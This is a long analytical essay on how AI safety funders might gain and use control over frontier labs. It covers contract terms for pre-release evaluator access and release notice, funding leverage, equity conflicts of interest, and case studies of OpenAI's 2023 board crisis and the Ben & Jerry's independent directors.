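| Gates Foundation's ban on Teachscape patents | Yes, since patent filings become public | Yes, by suing | Teachscape settled within weeks |
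| Gates Foundation's price terms with Serum | Yes, once UNICEF had agreed a price | Not publicly known | Serum sold at $2 a dose |
| Gates Foundation's access terms with BioNTech | Only for the diseases covered | Yes, by demanding a buy-back | They didn't cover COVID-19 |
| CEPI's right to make CureVac share technology | Not publicly known | Yes, in some circumstances | CEPI seems to have waived it |
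| Telenor's plan to give up its majority | Yes, with a six-year deadline | No | Telenor kept its majority |

The terms that held were all measurable. Telenor's was measurable too, but it didn't hold because Yunus had no way to enforce it. CEPI could enforce its right at CureVac and apparently gave it up, so a funder also has to be willing to use its remedy once the company has become important.

Six cases can't establish much more than that. Companies black out large parts of these contracts, and funders publicise their successes, so the table may leave out failures and successes that were never made public. The terms that held also required relatively little of the company. Vertex gave up roughly a tenth of its sales at most, and Serum sold to customers it wanted anyway. No company in the table kept a promise that required it to delay its most valuable product, and a safety funder would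 often need that kind of promise.

There is less evidence about what happens when someone buys the company. Some contracts explicitly continue the commitments after a change of control, including a ten-year one in Law Insider's collection, and Ben & Jerry's wrote its independent board's powers into its merger agreement with Unilever. The Gates Foundation signed access terms in 2021 with Exscientia, a British company that uses AI to design drugs. Recursion, an American rival, later bought Exscientia and filed the contract with US regulators in 2025, according to Law Insider's *Global Access Commitments Agreement* (2025). Recursion evidently still considered the contract relevant, but the filing doesn't prove that it has met the commitments.

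### Clauses for an AI lab

**Evaluator access.** The lab would give a named testing organisation access to every model above a stated size at least 30 days before anyone else outside the company can use it. The contract should specify the kind of access and include a version of the model without the usual safety filters, because evaluators who see only the finished product can't tell what the model would do if someone removed those filters. It should also let the evaluators publish their conclusions without the lab's approval, after removing anything that would help an attacker.

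In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before release. Those agreements were voluntary, and the institute wasn't a funder. No safety funder has announced a contract with a frontier lab that gives the same access to evaluators the funder chooses and provides a remedy if the lab refuses.

**Notice before release.** A lab that won't accept outside testing may still agree to tell the funder 21 days before it releases a model or starts using it widely inside the company. As with the deadline for a veto, the 21 days should start only when the funder has the test results. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a right to notice of some major actions, but no publicly known right to notice of releases. Giving notice is a small burden on the lab, so a funder should be suspicious if managers refuse.

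The Gates Foundation has attached **publication duties** to its funding for years. It agreed to give Pfizer $100 million towards a vaccine against infections in newborn babies on condition that Pfizer promptly publish what it learns, including trial results. Under a related term, Philips must collect data from women in poor countries as well as rich ones in return for $5 million towards its AI ultrasound devices. A frontier lab could promise to publish the results of its dangerous-capability tests within 90 days of each release. The lab will want an exception for information that would help someone build a weapon, which is reasonable as long as an outsider decides what qualifies.

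**Buy-back at a set price.** One of the foundation's contracts with Vir sets a minimum buy-back price of the original investment plus 5 per cent a year. For a $30 million stake in a lab, the minimum would be about $44 million after eight years, which would help the funder if the lab had failed but would be irrelevant if the stake was worth $5.5 billion. The price would deter a successful lab only if it exceeded the stake's market value and the lab had to pay the excess itself rather than find another buyer. A 20 per cent premium on $5.5 billion would be $1.1 billion. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce payments that look like punishments, so the funder's lawyers would have to justify the figure when they drafted the contract. No such buy-back at a frontier lab is publicly known.

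A donor has no shares to sell back, but it could ask the lab to agree to pay an independent safety charity a set percentage of its revenue over the previous year each time it releases a model without the promised notice or testing. At 1 per cent, a lab with revenue of $10 billion would owe $100 million for each breach. Managers might still pay that to release a model they expected to earn billions, so a funder that wants to stop such a release also needs a veto.

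## Staying a needed source of money

A lab can break a contract and pay damages later, but it can't spend money it hasn't received. A funder therefore has leverage as long as it is holding back a sum that is large for the lab and hard to replace.

A funder's leverage over a lab depends roughly on how much the lab would lose if the funder withheld its money. Suppose a funder still owes a lab $20 million and threatens to withhold it unless the managers accept a condition they dislike. If other investors would supply the same sum on terms 10 per cent worse, the lab would lose $2 million by refusing, so the managers will reject any condition they would pay more than that to avoid. If nobody else would supply the money and the lab would have to close, they will accept almost any condition.

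The same calculation shows how much money a safety funder would need later on. In the earlier example, a three-month delay to a popular model cost the lab $1.5 billion. A funder whose money is 10 per cent cheaper than the alternatives would have to withhold $15 billion to make that delay worth accepting.

### Instalments, matches and computing credits

Elon Musk tried withholding money from OpenAI in 2017. Two years earlier, he had told his co-founders that he would cover whatever part of a $1 billion commitment other donors didn't provide. He stopped paying while negotiating for majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit arm. According to the account OpenAI published in 2024 after Musk sued it, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. OpenAI had an interest in telling the story this way, but Musk didn't get control. Despite the size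 of his pledge, one other rich donor was enough to replace his funding.

**Staged payments** stop giving a funder leverage once the last instalment arrives, or earlier if the lab can raise the remainder elsewhere. Funders can also give up this leverage by paying early. AMD, which makes AI chips, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as deliveries and use of its chips reached set milestones, but it paid $2.5 billion of this at once at the IPO (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google likewise paid $10 billion in cash out of $20 billion that had been conditional. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that $12.5 billion. A safety funder would face the same temptation if a lab offered it shares in a popular round in exchange for paying early.

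In a **matching commitment**, the funder adds a dollar for every dollar that the lab or other donors put towards a purpose. Suppose a lab plans to spend $2 million on safety research, and a funder offers to match that spending up to $5 million. Each extra dollar of research now costs the lab 50 cents, so its managers may well spend more. Once the lab would spend over $5 million anyway, the match gives it no reason to spend more. The managers can also claim the match by relabelling other work as safety research, so the contract needs to define safety research and require an audit. Musk's 2015 promise, by contrast, gave other donors a reason to hold back, because he would owe less if they gave more.

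A **computing credit** pays for time on a particular provider's machines. Microsoft reportedly supplied much of its investment in OpenAI this way. Credits suit a cloud company because they cost it less than their face value and the lab builds its systems around the provider's equipment. A safety funder could buy computing time and reserve it for safety experiments. The funder could monitor how the lab used this time and cut it off fairly easily, but the lab could respond by moving its own computers from safety work to products.

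Computing credits give a funder little influence once the lab has several suppliers. Anthropic's announcement of its $65 billion funding round in May 2026, also published by the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026), listed new computing agreements with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX. A foundation's credits would also be tiny next to the lab's computing bills. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, which are nearly all for computing and infrastructure, falls due in the year after September 2026. A $10 million credit would cover about 75 minutes of that year's commitments.

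### How far the price rose

In 2017, Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year covered roughly a third of OpenAI's spending. OpenAI says its donors gave about $130 million in total. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed up to $13 billion by early 2023.

Anthropic's first round raised nearly as much as OpenAI received in donations. The table compares later sums with this early money. It slightly overstates how much safety funders contributed, because some of OpenAI's donors were not safety funders.

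| Lab | Source of money | Sum | Multiple of the early money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donations | About $130 million | 1 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, 2019 to 2023 | Up to $13 billion | 100 |
| OpenAI | SoftBank and co-investors, 2025 | Up to $40 billion | About 310 |
| OpenAI | Round of March 2026 | $122 billion | About 940 |
| Anthropic | First round, 2021 | $124 million | 1 |
| Anthropic | Round of February 2026 | $30 billion | About 240 |
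| Anthropic | Round of May 2026 | $65 billion | About 520 |
| Anthropic | IPO and private sale, November 2026 | About $117 billion after costs | About 940 |

Customers also provide far more money than the early funders did. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in as much as its entire first funding round about every 16 hours.

Anthropic still needs a great deal of money. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years, several times its cash even after the IPO. But no foundation could cover a noticeable part of that gap, which only customers, lenders and very large investors can fill.

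### What the large cheques bought

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, used money it hadn't yet paid to press OpenAI to change its structure. The restructuring would end OpenAI's profit cap, and if it wasn't complete by the end of 2025, the $40 billion round SoftBank led that year could shrink to $20 billion. Investors in an earlier $6.6 billion round could ask for their money back if OpenAI hadn't restructured within two years. Taylor, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, said the change would let the company raise the capital its mission required.

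SoftBank did not steer OpenAI's managers by the definition used here, because the managers also wanted to restructure. Its deadline pressured everyone who might have refused, including the nonprofit's directors and the two attorneys general. A safety funder's condition would normally conflict with the managers' plans, so SoftBank's success is weak evidence that such a condition would work, even with $20 billion at stake.

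Microsoft mostly got commercial rights for its money. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, obtained an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model in 2020, and built later models into its own products. Not all of these rights lasted, and by December 2026 OpenAI was planning to offer a new model on Amazon's cloud on the day of its release.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed Sam Altman. It then gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

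Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases, which gave Microsoft something close to the right to delay a launch that a safety funder would want. But in late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. A funder that expects to profit from a launch is a poor choice to hold the right to delay it.

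Large funders may even use their leverage against safety. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who notes that venture investors could use staged funding to press a lab to give safety a lower priority, and that technology companies could use their influence to put their own interests first. A safety funder that offers money in stages may therefore be competing with a larger funder whose instalments carry the opposite condition.

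Amazon's investment in Anthropic brought it a very large customer. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that converted into non-voting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. Under the same agreement, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, which is at least four times Amazon's new investment.

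Zinner puts Amazon's non-voting holding after the IPO at 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google's at 13.4 per cent. Amazon's figure is above the 12 per cent cap that Rijo found in its contract, perhaps because the two percentages count shares differently. According to Anthropic, these non-voting shares, called Class N, generally become ordinary voting shares if Amazon or Google sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the buyer can gain votes that the seller didn't have.

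The seven companies in the private sale, which included Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, paid Anthropic about $26.0 billion on the same non-voting terms. Most of them also supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Supply contracts give these companies a different kind of leverage, because the contracts set when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of debt owed by a company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. Anthropic could replace Amazon's remaining $20 billion with its own cash, but it could not quickly replace several gigawatts of computing capacity. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

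| Funder | Sum | What came with it | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy at OpenAI | $30 million | A board seat for its director | A known right to choose his successor |
| First-round investors in Anthropic | $124 million | A separate vote on changes to the trust | A vote that survived the IPO |
| FTX at Anthropic | About $500 million | Non-voting shares | A vote or a board seat |
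| Microsoft at OpenAI | Up to $13 billion | Licences, cloud exclusivity, shared approval of releases, later an observer | A director |
| SoftBank and co-investors at OpenAI | Up to $40 billion | A deadline for the restructuring | A power to appoint directors |
| Amazon at Anthropic | Up to $33 billion | Over $100 billion of cloud orders | An ordinary vote |

Funders who put in tens of millions of dollars got a board seat or a separate class vote, but only at labs that had almost no other money. Those who put in billions got licences and customers. Funding in the tens of billions helped change a lab's legal form, in a direction its managers already favoured. None of these funders got enough votes to overrule the managers.

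A safety funder with $50 million should therefore invest it in a lab's first round and ask for rights that last after the money is spent. If it invests $5 billion five years later, it will probably be offered the same non-voting shares as Amazon. It might do better to hold back part of its money from the start and tie those payments to specific safety measures.

### When the funder needs the lab

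A funder that holds shares in a successful lab can end up depending on it. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, while its grants that year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, about 40 times its 2025 grants.

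About $26.8 billion of that interest is rights to more shares. This is presumably the warrant that pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, so part of the Foundation's wealth depends on very fast growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat at about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below internal projections. Directors asked to stop a launch in such a quarter will know that doing so could reduce the Foundation's assets.

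The Foundation's defenders can point to what those assets may pay for. The 2025 grants went to 208 organisations, listed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), for purposes such as AI literacy and technology training for young people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported that the Foundation planned to spend $1 billion that year, partly on protecting society from AI risks such as biological threats. The Foundation's safety committee also twice requested delays despite the size of the stake.

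Money from Anthropic's founders and employees reaches many of the people who might otherwise criticise the company. The founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Employees could add a great deal more, although many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money will probably reach nonprofits linked to effective altruism, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has long funded AI safety work.

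Tallinn and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and are also two of the best-known donors to AI safety. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Tallinn among those likely to gain from the listing. Funding for the safety groups they support therefore depends partly on Anthropic's share price, even if those groups have never dealt with the company.

This wealth could do a lot of good. One per cent of the founders' pledge would give safety research about $1.1 billion, 37 times the grant that came with a board seat at OpenAI. A safety funder that refused to own shares would leave those gains to investors who would mostly spend them on other things. Employees also disagree with one another, and some may fund groups that want Anthropic to slow down.

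But a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the value of the same pledge by $11.2 billion. A safety nonprofit with a budget of $10 million might get $6 million of it from Anthropic's staff. If the share price halved and the staff gave the same number of shares, the nonprofit would lose $3 million and perhaps a third of its researchers. Its director could hesitate to call for a ban on Anthropic's next model even if nobody threatened the nonprofit's funding. A shareholder who supports a delay also faces a loss they can calculate, while the harm they hope to prevent may never happen.

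Some people inside the labs have given up money to avoid this conflict. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over AI safety two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His decision made his criticism harder to dismiss, though it can't show how much equity changes other people's judgement.

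Shares can also come with explicit restrictions on criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they disparaged the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public. A safety funder should check its own share agreements for similar restrictions.

### Divestment and recusal

A funder can remove the conflict by selling its shares, but selling early can be very expensive. In 2024, FTX's administrators sold a large part of its Anthropic stake for a reported $884 million, when investors valued Anthropic at a small fraction of its $1.5 trillion IPO valuation. A safety foundation that had sold a similar stake then would have given up many times that sum in later grants.

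A fixed schedule for selling shares is a reasonable compromise. The funder could commit, when it invests, to sell a fifth of its shares each year once the lab is listed, whatever the news. It would still benefit from much of the lab's growth, and its staff would have less reason to worry about how criticising the lab in public might affect the share price that day. A schedule also reduces the risk that a funder with a director on the board will trade on inside information.

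Giving the shares to charity removes only some of the donor's ties to the lab. Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. He no longer profits personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give if Anthropic does well. The donor may also keep the votes. Dario Amodei votes 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

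Recusal means a person with a stake leaves a decision to somebody else. This works at a large foundation, where a programme officer with no shares in the lab can decide whether to fund one of its critics. It works badly when one person's fortune pays for everything, because the officer still knows whose money it is. The funder could instead give a fixed sum in cash to an independent grant-maker several years in advance, with no right to take it back. Nonprofits can sell donated shares at once, keep a year's spending in reserve, and limit how much of their budget comes from any one lab's staff.

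A funder should also keep its control rights separate from its shares, so that it can sell shares without losing control. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares already allow this. Selling 5 per cent of its stake each year would raise about $7 billion at the end-of-2025 valuation, seven times what the foundation planned to spend in 2026. After each sale, it would also have less money to lose by demanding a delay.

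## Using the power: dismissals, vetoes and what followed

A safety funder that secures a real control right still has to decide when to use it. Directors responsible for protecting a company's mission have openly used such rights, against strong opposition, at two companies. In 2021 the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to end its sales in Israeli settlements, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Neither group got what it wanted, and nearly all of the directors who took part have since left their boards.

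### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Six people sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The three outside directors were Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The board had unusually clear authority to put the mission ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter quote a notice to every investor saying it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

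On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned the news only shortly before the public did.

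The directors gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done. By Sunday Murati and other executives were trying to bring him back. The directors therefore replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and supplied its computers, so anyone who moved could have resumed much of their work. If the signatories had left, the directors would have been in charge of a company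 with almost no staff.

Many employees were also waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale in doubt.

By 22 November Altman had his job back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined. The share sale went ahead, and Altman regained his board seat the following March.

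### Whether safety was the reason

People who were there disagree about how much the dismissal had to do with safety. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff the next day that it was about a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with safety. Shear also said no specific disagreement about safety was behind it. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

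In a 2025 deposition, however, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the three outside directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Murati testified in May 2026 that Altman had not told her the truth when he said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions.

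These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews have a safety problem even if they aren't worried about a particular model. Fried and Reiter write that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons", which seems about right. But the episode is weak evidence about whether a veto over releases would work. The directors weren't trying to stop a release, and employees who would fight for a popular chief executive might have tolerated a month's delay to a product.

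### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. In 2000 Unilever, the consumer goods group, offered $43.60 a share, compared with $38 from a group that included Cohen (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). Ben & Jerry's board insisted that any buyer accept independent directors who would protect the company's social mission, and Unilever agreed.

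The merger agreement created a board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could remove one. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance, operations and anything else the agreements did not give to the board. It also appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff.

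This worked without a public fight for two decades. The independent directors campaigned through ice cream flavours and social media. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say Unilever dropped the plan after they objected that closure would devastate the local economy and breach the social mission, and if that is right, they steered the company. More than once, they also considered suing Unilever, so relations were less friendly than they looked from outside.

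The conflict that ended this arrangement began in 2020, when the directors told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank and the company removed those areas from the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger. He kept selling there because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers based on where they live. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

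The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement" to that announcement, against the directors' wishes. The directors had to tell the broadcaster NBC that the statement did not represent their position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a very short period, but it also published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. That period also includes Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business, so the ice cream dispute can't account for all of the fall.

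In June 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors by settling Zinger's lawsuit over his licence. It gave him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued after the deal had closed. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction, but a judge refused to halt the arrangement because the company had not shown such damage. A court might also refuse to enforce a similar clause for a safety funder.

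The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups, and in 2023 it added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. But it rejected the charities chosen by Anuradha Mittal, chair of the independent directors, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again over the missing payments and what they called censorship of their statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring them.

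### How the independent directors lost their seats

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a stake of just under 20 per cent. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served. This ended the terms of Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees.

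Earlier that year, van den Hoek had concluded that the independent directors' formal control of the board was "surprisingly resilient", far more so than Unilever's contractual promises. This fitted the evidence at the time, but the protections concerned who could choose and remove directors, and Magnum got round them by changing who was eligible to serve.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes his finding that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missing payments for themselves, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Magnum has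 replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte as new independent directors. They have experience in civil rights, economic equality and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*), so they may well share many of their predecessors' views. Cohen says the company appointed them improperly, while its spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

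The charitable foundation that Ben & Jerry's had funded since before the merger says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its money. Magnum calls this a "mischaracterization". Ben & Jerry's sales rose 9 per cent in the year to September, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026).

A funder can write terms that guard against most of what went wrong here. The charter should forbid new eligibility rules for guardians unless the guardians agree, and it should let them sue in the company's name and at the company's expense. Their budget should not depend on the owner's goodwill. The restrictions should also bind the parent company. At Ben & Jerry's, the parent could sell rights that the subsidiary's directors wanted to withhold.

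| Who had this power? | OpenAI, November 2023 | Ben & Jerry's, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the guardians' successors | The guardians | The guardians |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The guardians | Unilever |
| Directing the staff | The chief executive, whom the guardians appointed | The chief executive, whom Unilever appointed |
| Making the decision pointless | Microsoft, by hiring the staff | Unilever, by selling the Israeli rights |

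### Guardians who do too little

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to give in to commercial pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees who own shares "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the social mission. It concludes that a drift towards profit may be "inevitable". Soon after Altman's return, the law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that a lab's need for huge investments would defeat even creative governance.

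OpenAI's staff behaved much as this theory predicts. They had shares to sell, and Microsoft had a large investment to protect. But employees with no shares might also have preferred a leader they knew to directors who wouldn't explain themselves, and the letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered. The theory explains the directors less well. They were willing to risk the whole business, so they had not drifted towards profit, and commercial pressure defeated them only after they had acted.

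Ben & Jerry's fits less well. Its directors became more confrontational, and employees reportedly walked out in protest against Unilever when the brand's chief executive left in 2025. The employees' support made little difference, because most of the value of an ice cream company lies in its brand and factories, which Unilever owned. A frontier lab depends much more on its staff, so it matters more whether employees support its guardians.

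### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which guardians may harm investors and also defeat their own purpose, because they answer to nobody and have no financial incentive to judge well. They call this "double trouble" and find it in both cases. They disclose that Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

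The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the settlements, and Zinger now has a permanent right to sell there. Fried and Reiter are clearly correct on that point. But the directors also obtained promises of millions of dollars for causes they cared about, and Zinger did not get the English-language brand name. If the directors did save the Waterbury plant, their two decades of quiet influence should count too.

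Fried and Reiter add that the directors went beyond their remit, because the agreement tied them to the company's "historical" mission, on matters such as sustainable farming and charity. But the agreement also let the mission evolve, and the company's stated aims included nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice. A lab's guardians could have the same argument about whether "safety" covers job losses or military contracts. It is better to settle this when drafting the purpose.

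At OpenAI, the dismissal failed to remove Altman. Fried told Gioino that it also made OpenAI less safe, because the directors who cared about safety have left, as have leading researchers who shared their concerns. Fried and Reiter point out that Sutskever and Murati left to start competing companies. Gioino adds that neither company adopted a guardian structure.

This part of the argument is harder to establish. Safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI since at least 2020, before the board had dismissed anyone, and Sutskever might have left sooner if the directors had kept Altman and ignored the memo. The potential harm to investors also never materialised, and OpenAI's value rose from $86 billion to about $500 billion in two years.

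The sample is only three companies, and it is biased towards open conflict, because dismissals are widely reported but there is no public record when a guardian privately talks a chief executive out of something. The two cases show that open confrontation can go very badly, but not how often guardians do more harm than good.

### Toner and McCauley's case for regulation

Writing in The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley instead concluded from their own defeat that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They said they had joined OpenAI's board believing that the company's structure might let it govern itself. They now thought governments needed to start building effective regulation, but warned against rules that the leading companies could shape to keep out competitors.

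Regulation would help most with the problem of staff leaving. OpenAI's employees could threaten to move to Microsoft because the nonprofit's mission did not apply there. If the law had required the same safety reviews at both companies, employees could not have avoided them by moving. Fried and Reiter partly agree. They expect guardians at one or two firms to do little good, because firms without guardians will take up whatever profitable work the guardians refuse.

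OpenAI's later history also offers some support for outside regulation. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California preserved the nonprofit's control, which its former directors had no power to do. But regulation would not have solved the problem those directors faced in 2023, because even when a law requires a safety review, someone inside the company still has to notice if the chief executive misreports it.

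The Ben & Jerry's case shows that a safety funder can't assume legislators and judges will take its side. Israeli law blocked the directors' first attempt, American states punished Unilever for the second, and a federal court then ruled that the directors could not sue for the company. A safety funder has good reason to support regulation, but it will still want control rights for the years before a law takes effect and for the risks that the law doesn't cover.

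### Preparing to use a control right

Guardians can improve their chances by preparing before they vote. OpenAI's directors had prepared somewhat, but what they left undone helps explain how they lost.

**Guardians should have evidence ready to publish.** They should write a dated account of what happened, have lawyers check it, and get the witnesses' permission to release it within an hour of the decision. OpenAI's directors had plenty of evidence, including Sutskever's memo, but nothing they were ready to publish. Much of the evidence had come from Murati, who was still working for Altman.

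This omission probably hurt them most. The staff had only one vague sentence to weigh against a chief executive they liked, and a few well-documented examples might have persuaded many of them to wait. Some would have signed anyway to protect their shares. Publishing also carries legal risks. Mittal, for example, is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and in September 2026 Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

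**A board that dismisses a chief executive needs a successor and the support of key staff.** Murati, the first successor OpenAI's directors chose, held the job for about two days and did not accept the decision to dismiss Altman. By the time Shear replaced her, the staff revolt was well under way. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, had a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk ready to chair the company's new board.

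Before a dismissal, guardians need a successor who has read the evidence and agreed in writing to stay for at least six months. They should also know which researchers the next model depends on, and have reason to think most of them would stay. With both, OpenAI's directors might well have kept their seats. But each person guardians consult could leak the plan. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the risk of a leak is 14 per cent with three people and 40 per cent with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Guardians should therefore consult only the successor and two or three research leaders before the announcement.

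Before using its power, a board should work out what investors will do. OpenAI's directors apparently did not foresee that Microsoft could offer the entire staff jobs by Monday, even though Microsoft had the money, the computers and a licence to the models. Foreseeing the offer would not have been enough to stop it. If the directors had warned Nadella a week earlier, he might have helped Altman organise sooner.

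They could have removed one reason to sign the letter by waiting until the share sale closed, or by getting Thrive to confirm that it would still buy. The better protection against Microsoft had to be written into the investment agreement years earlier. The agreement could have suspended Microsoft's licence if Microsoft hired more than, say, 20 of OpenAI's researchers within a year. Lawyers would need to check such a clause against competition and employment law, and a large investor would resist it.

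Smaller steps are worth trying before a dismissal. The four OpenAI directors who voted for the dismissal were a majority of the six-member board, so they could instead have ordered an outside investigation, required written notice of every release, or filled the board's empty seats. WilmerHale's review came after the dismissal, so it could only judge what the directors had done. An earlier review might have given them findings that the staff would respect, or persuaded them to choose another remedy.

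Toner has said the directors didn't do this because they believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he had any warning. The speed of his return suggests they were right to worry. But electing new directors would have given him much less warning than an investigation, because the board had already been arguing for months about who should fill its three vacancies. Three more independent members would have given the directors a larger majority and some colleagues with experience of a corporate crisis. Filling the seats first was probably their best option, even if they still intended to dismiss him a few months later.

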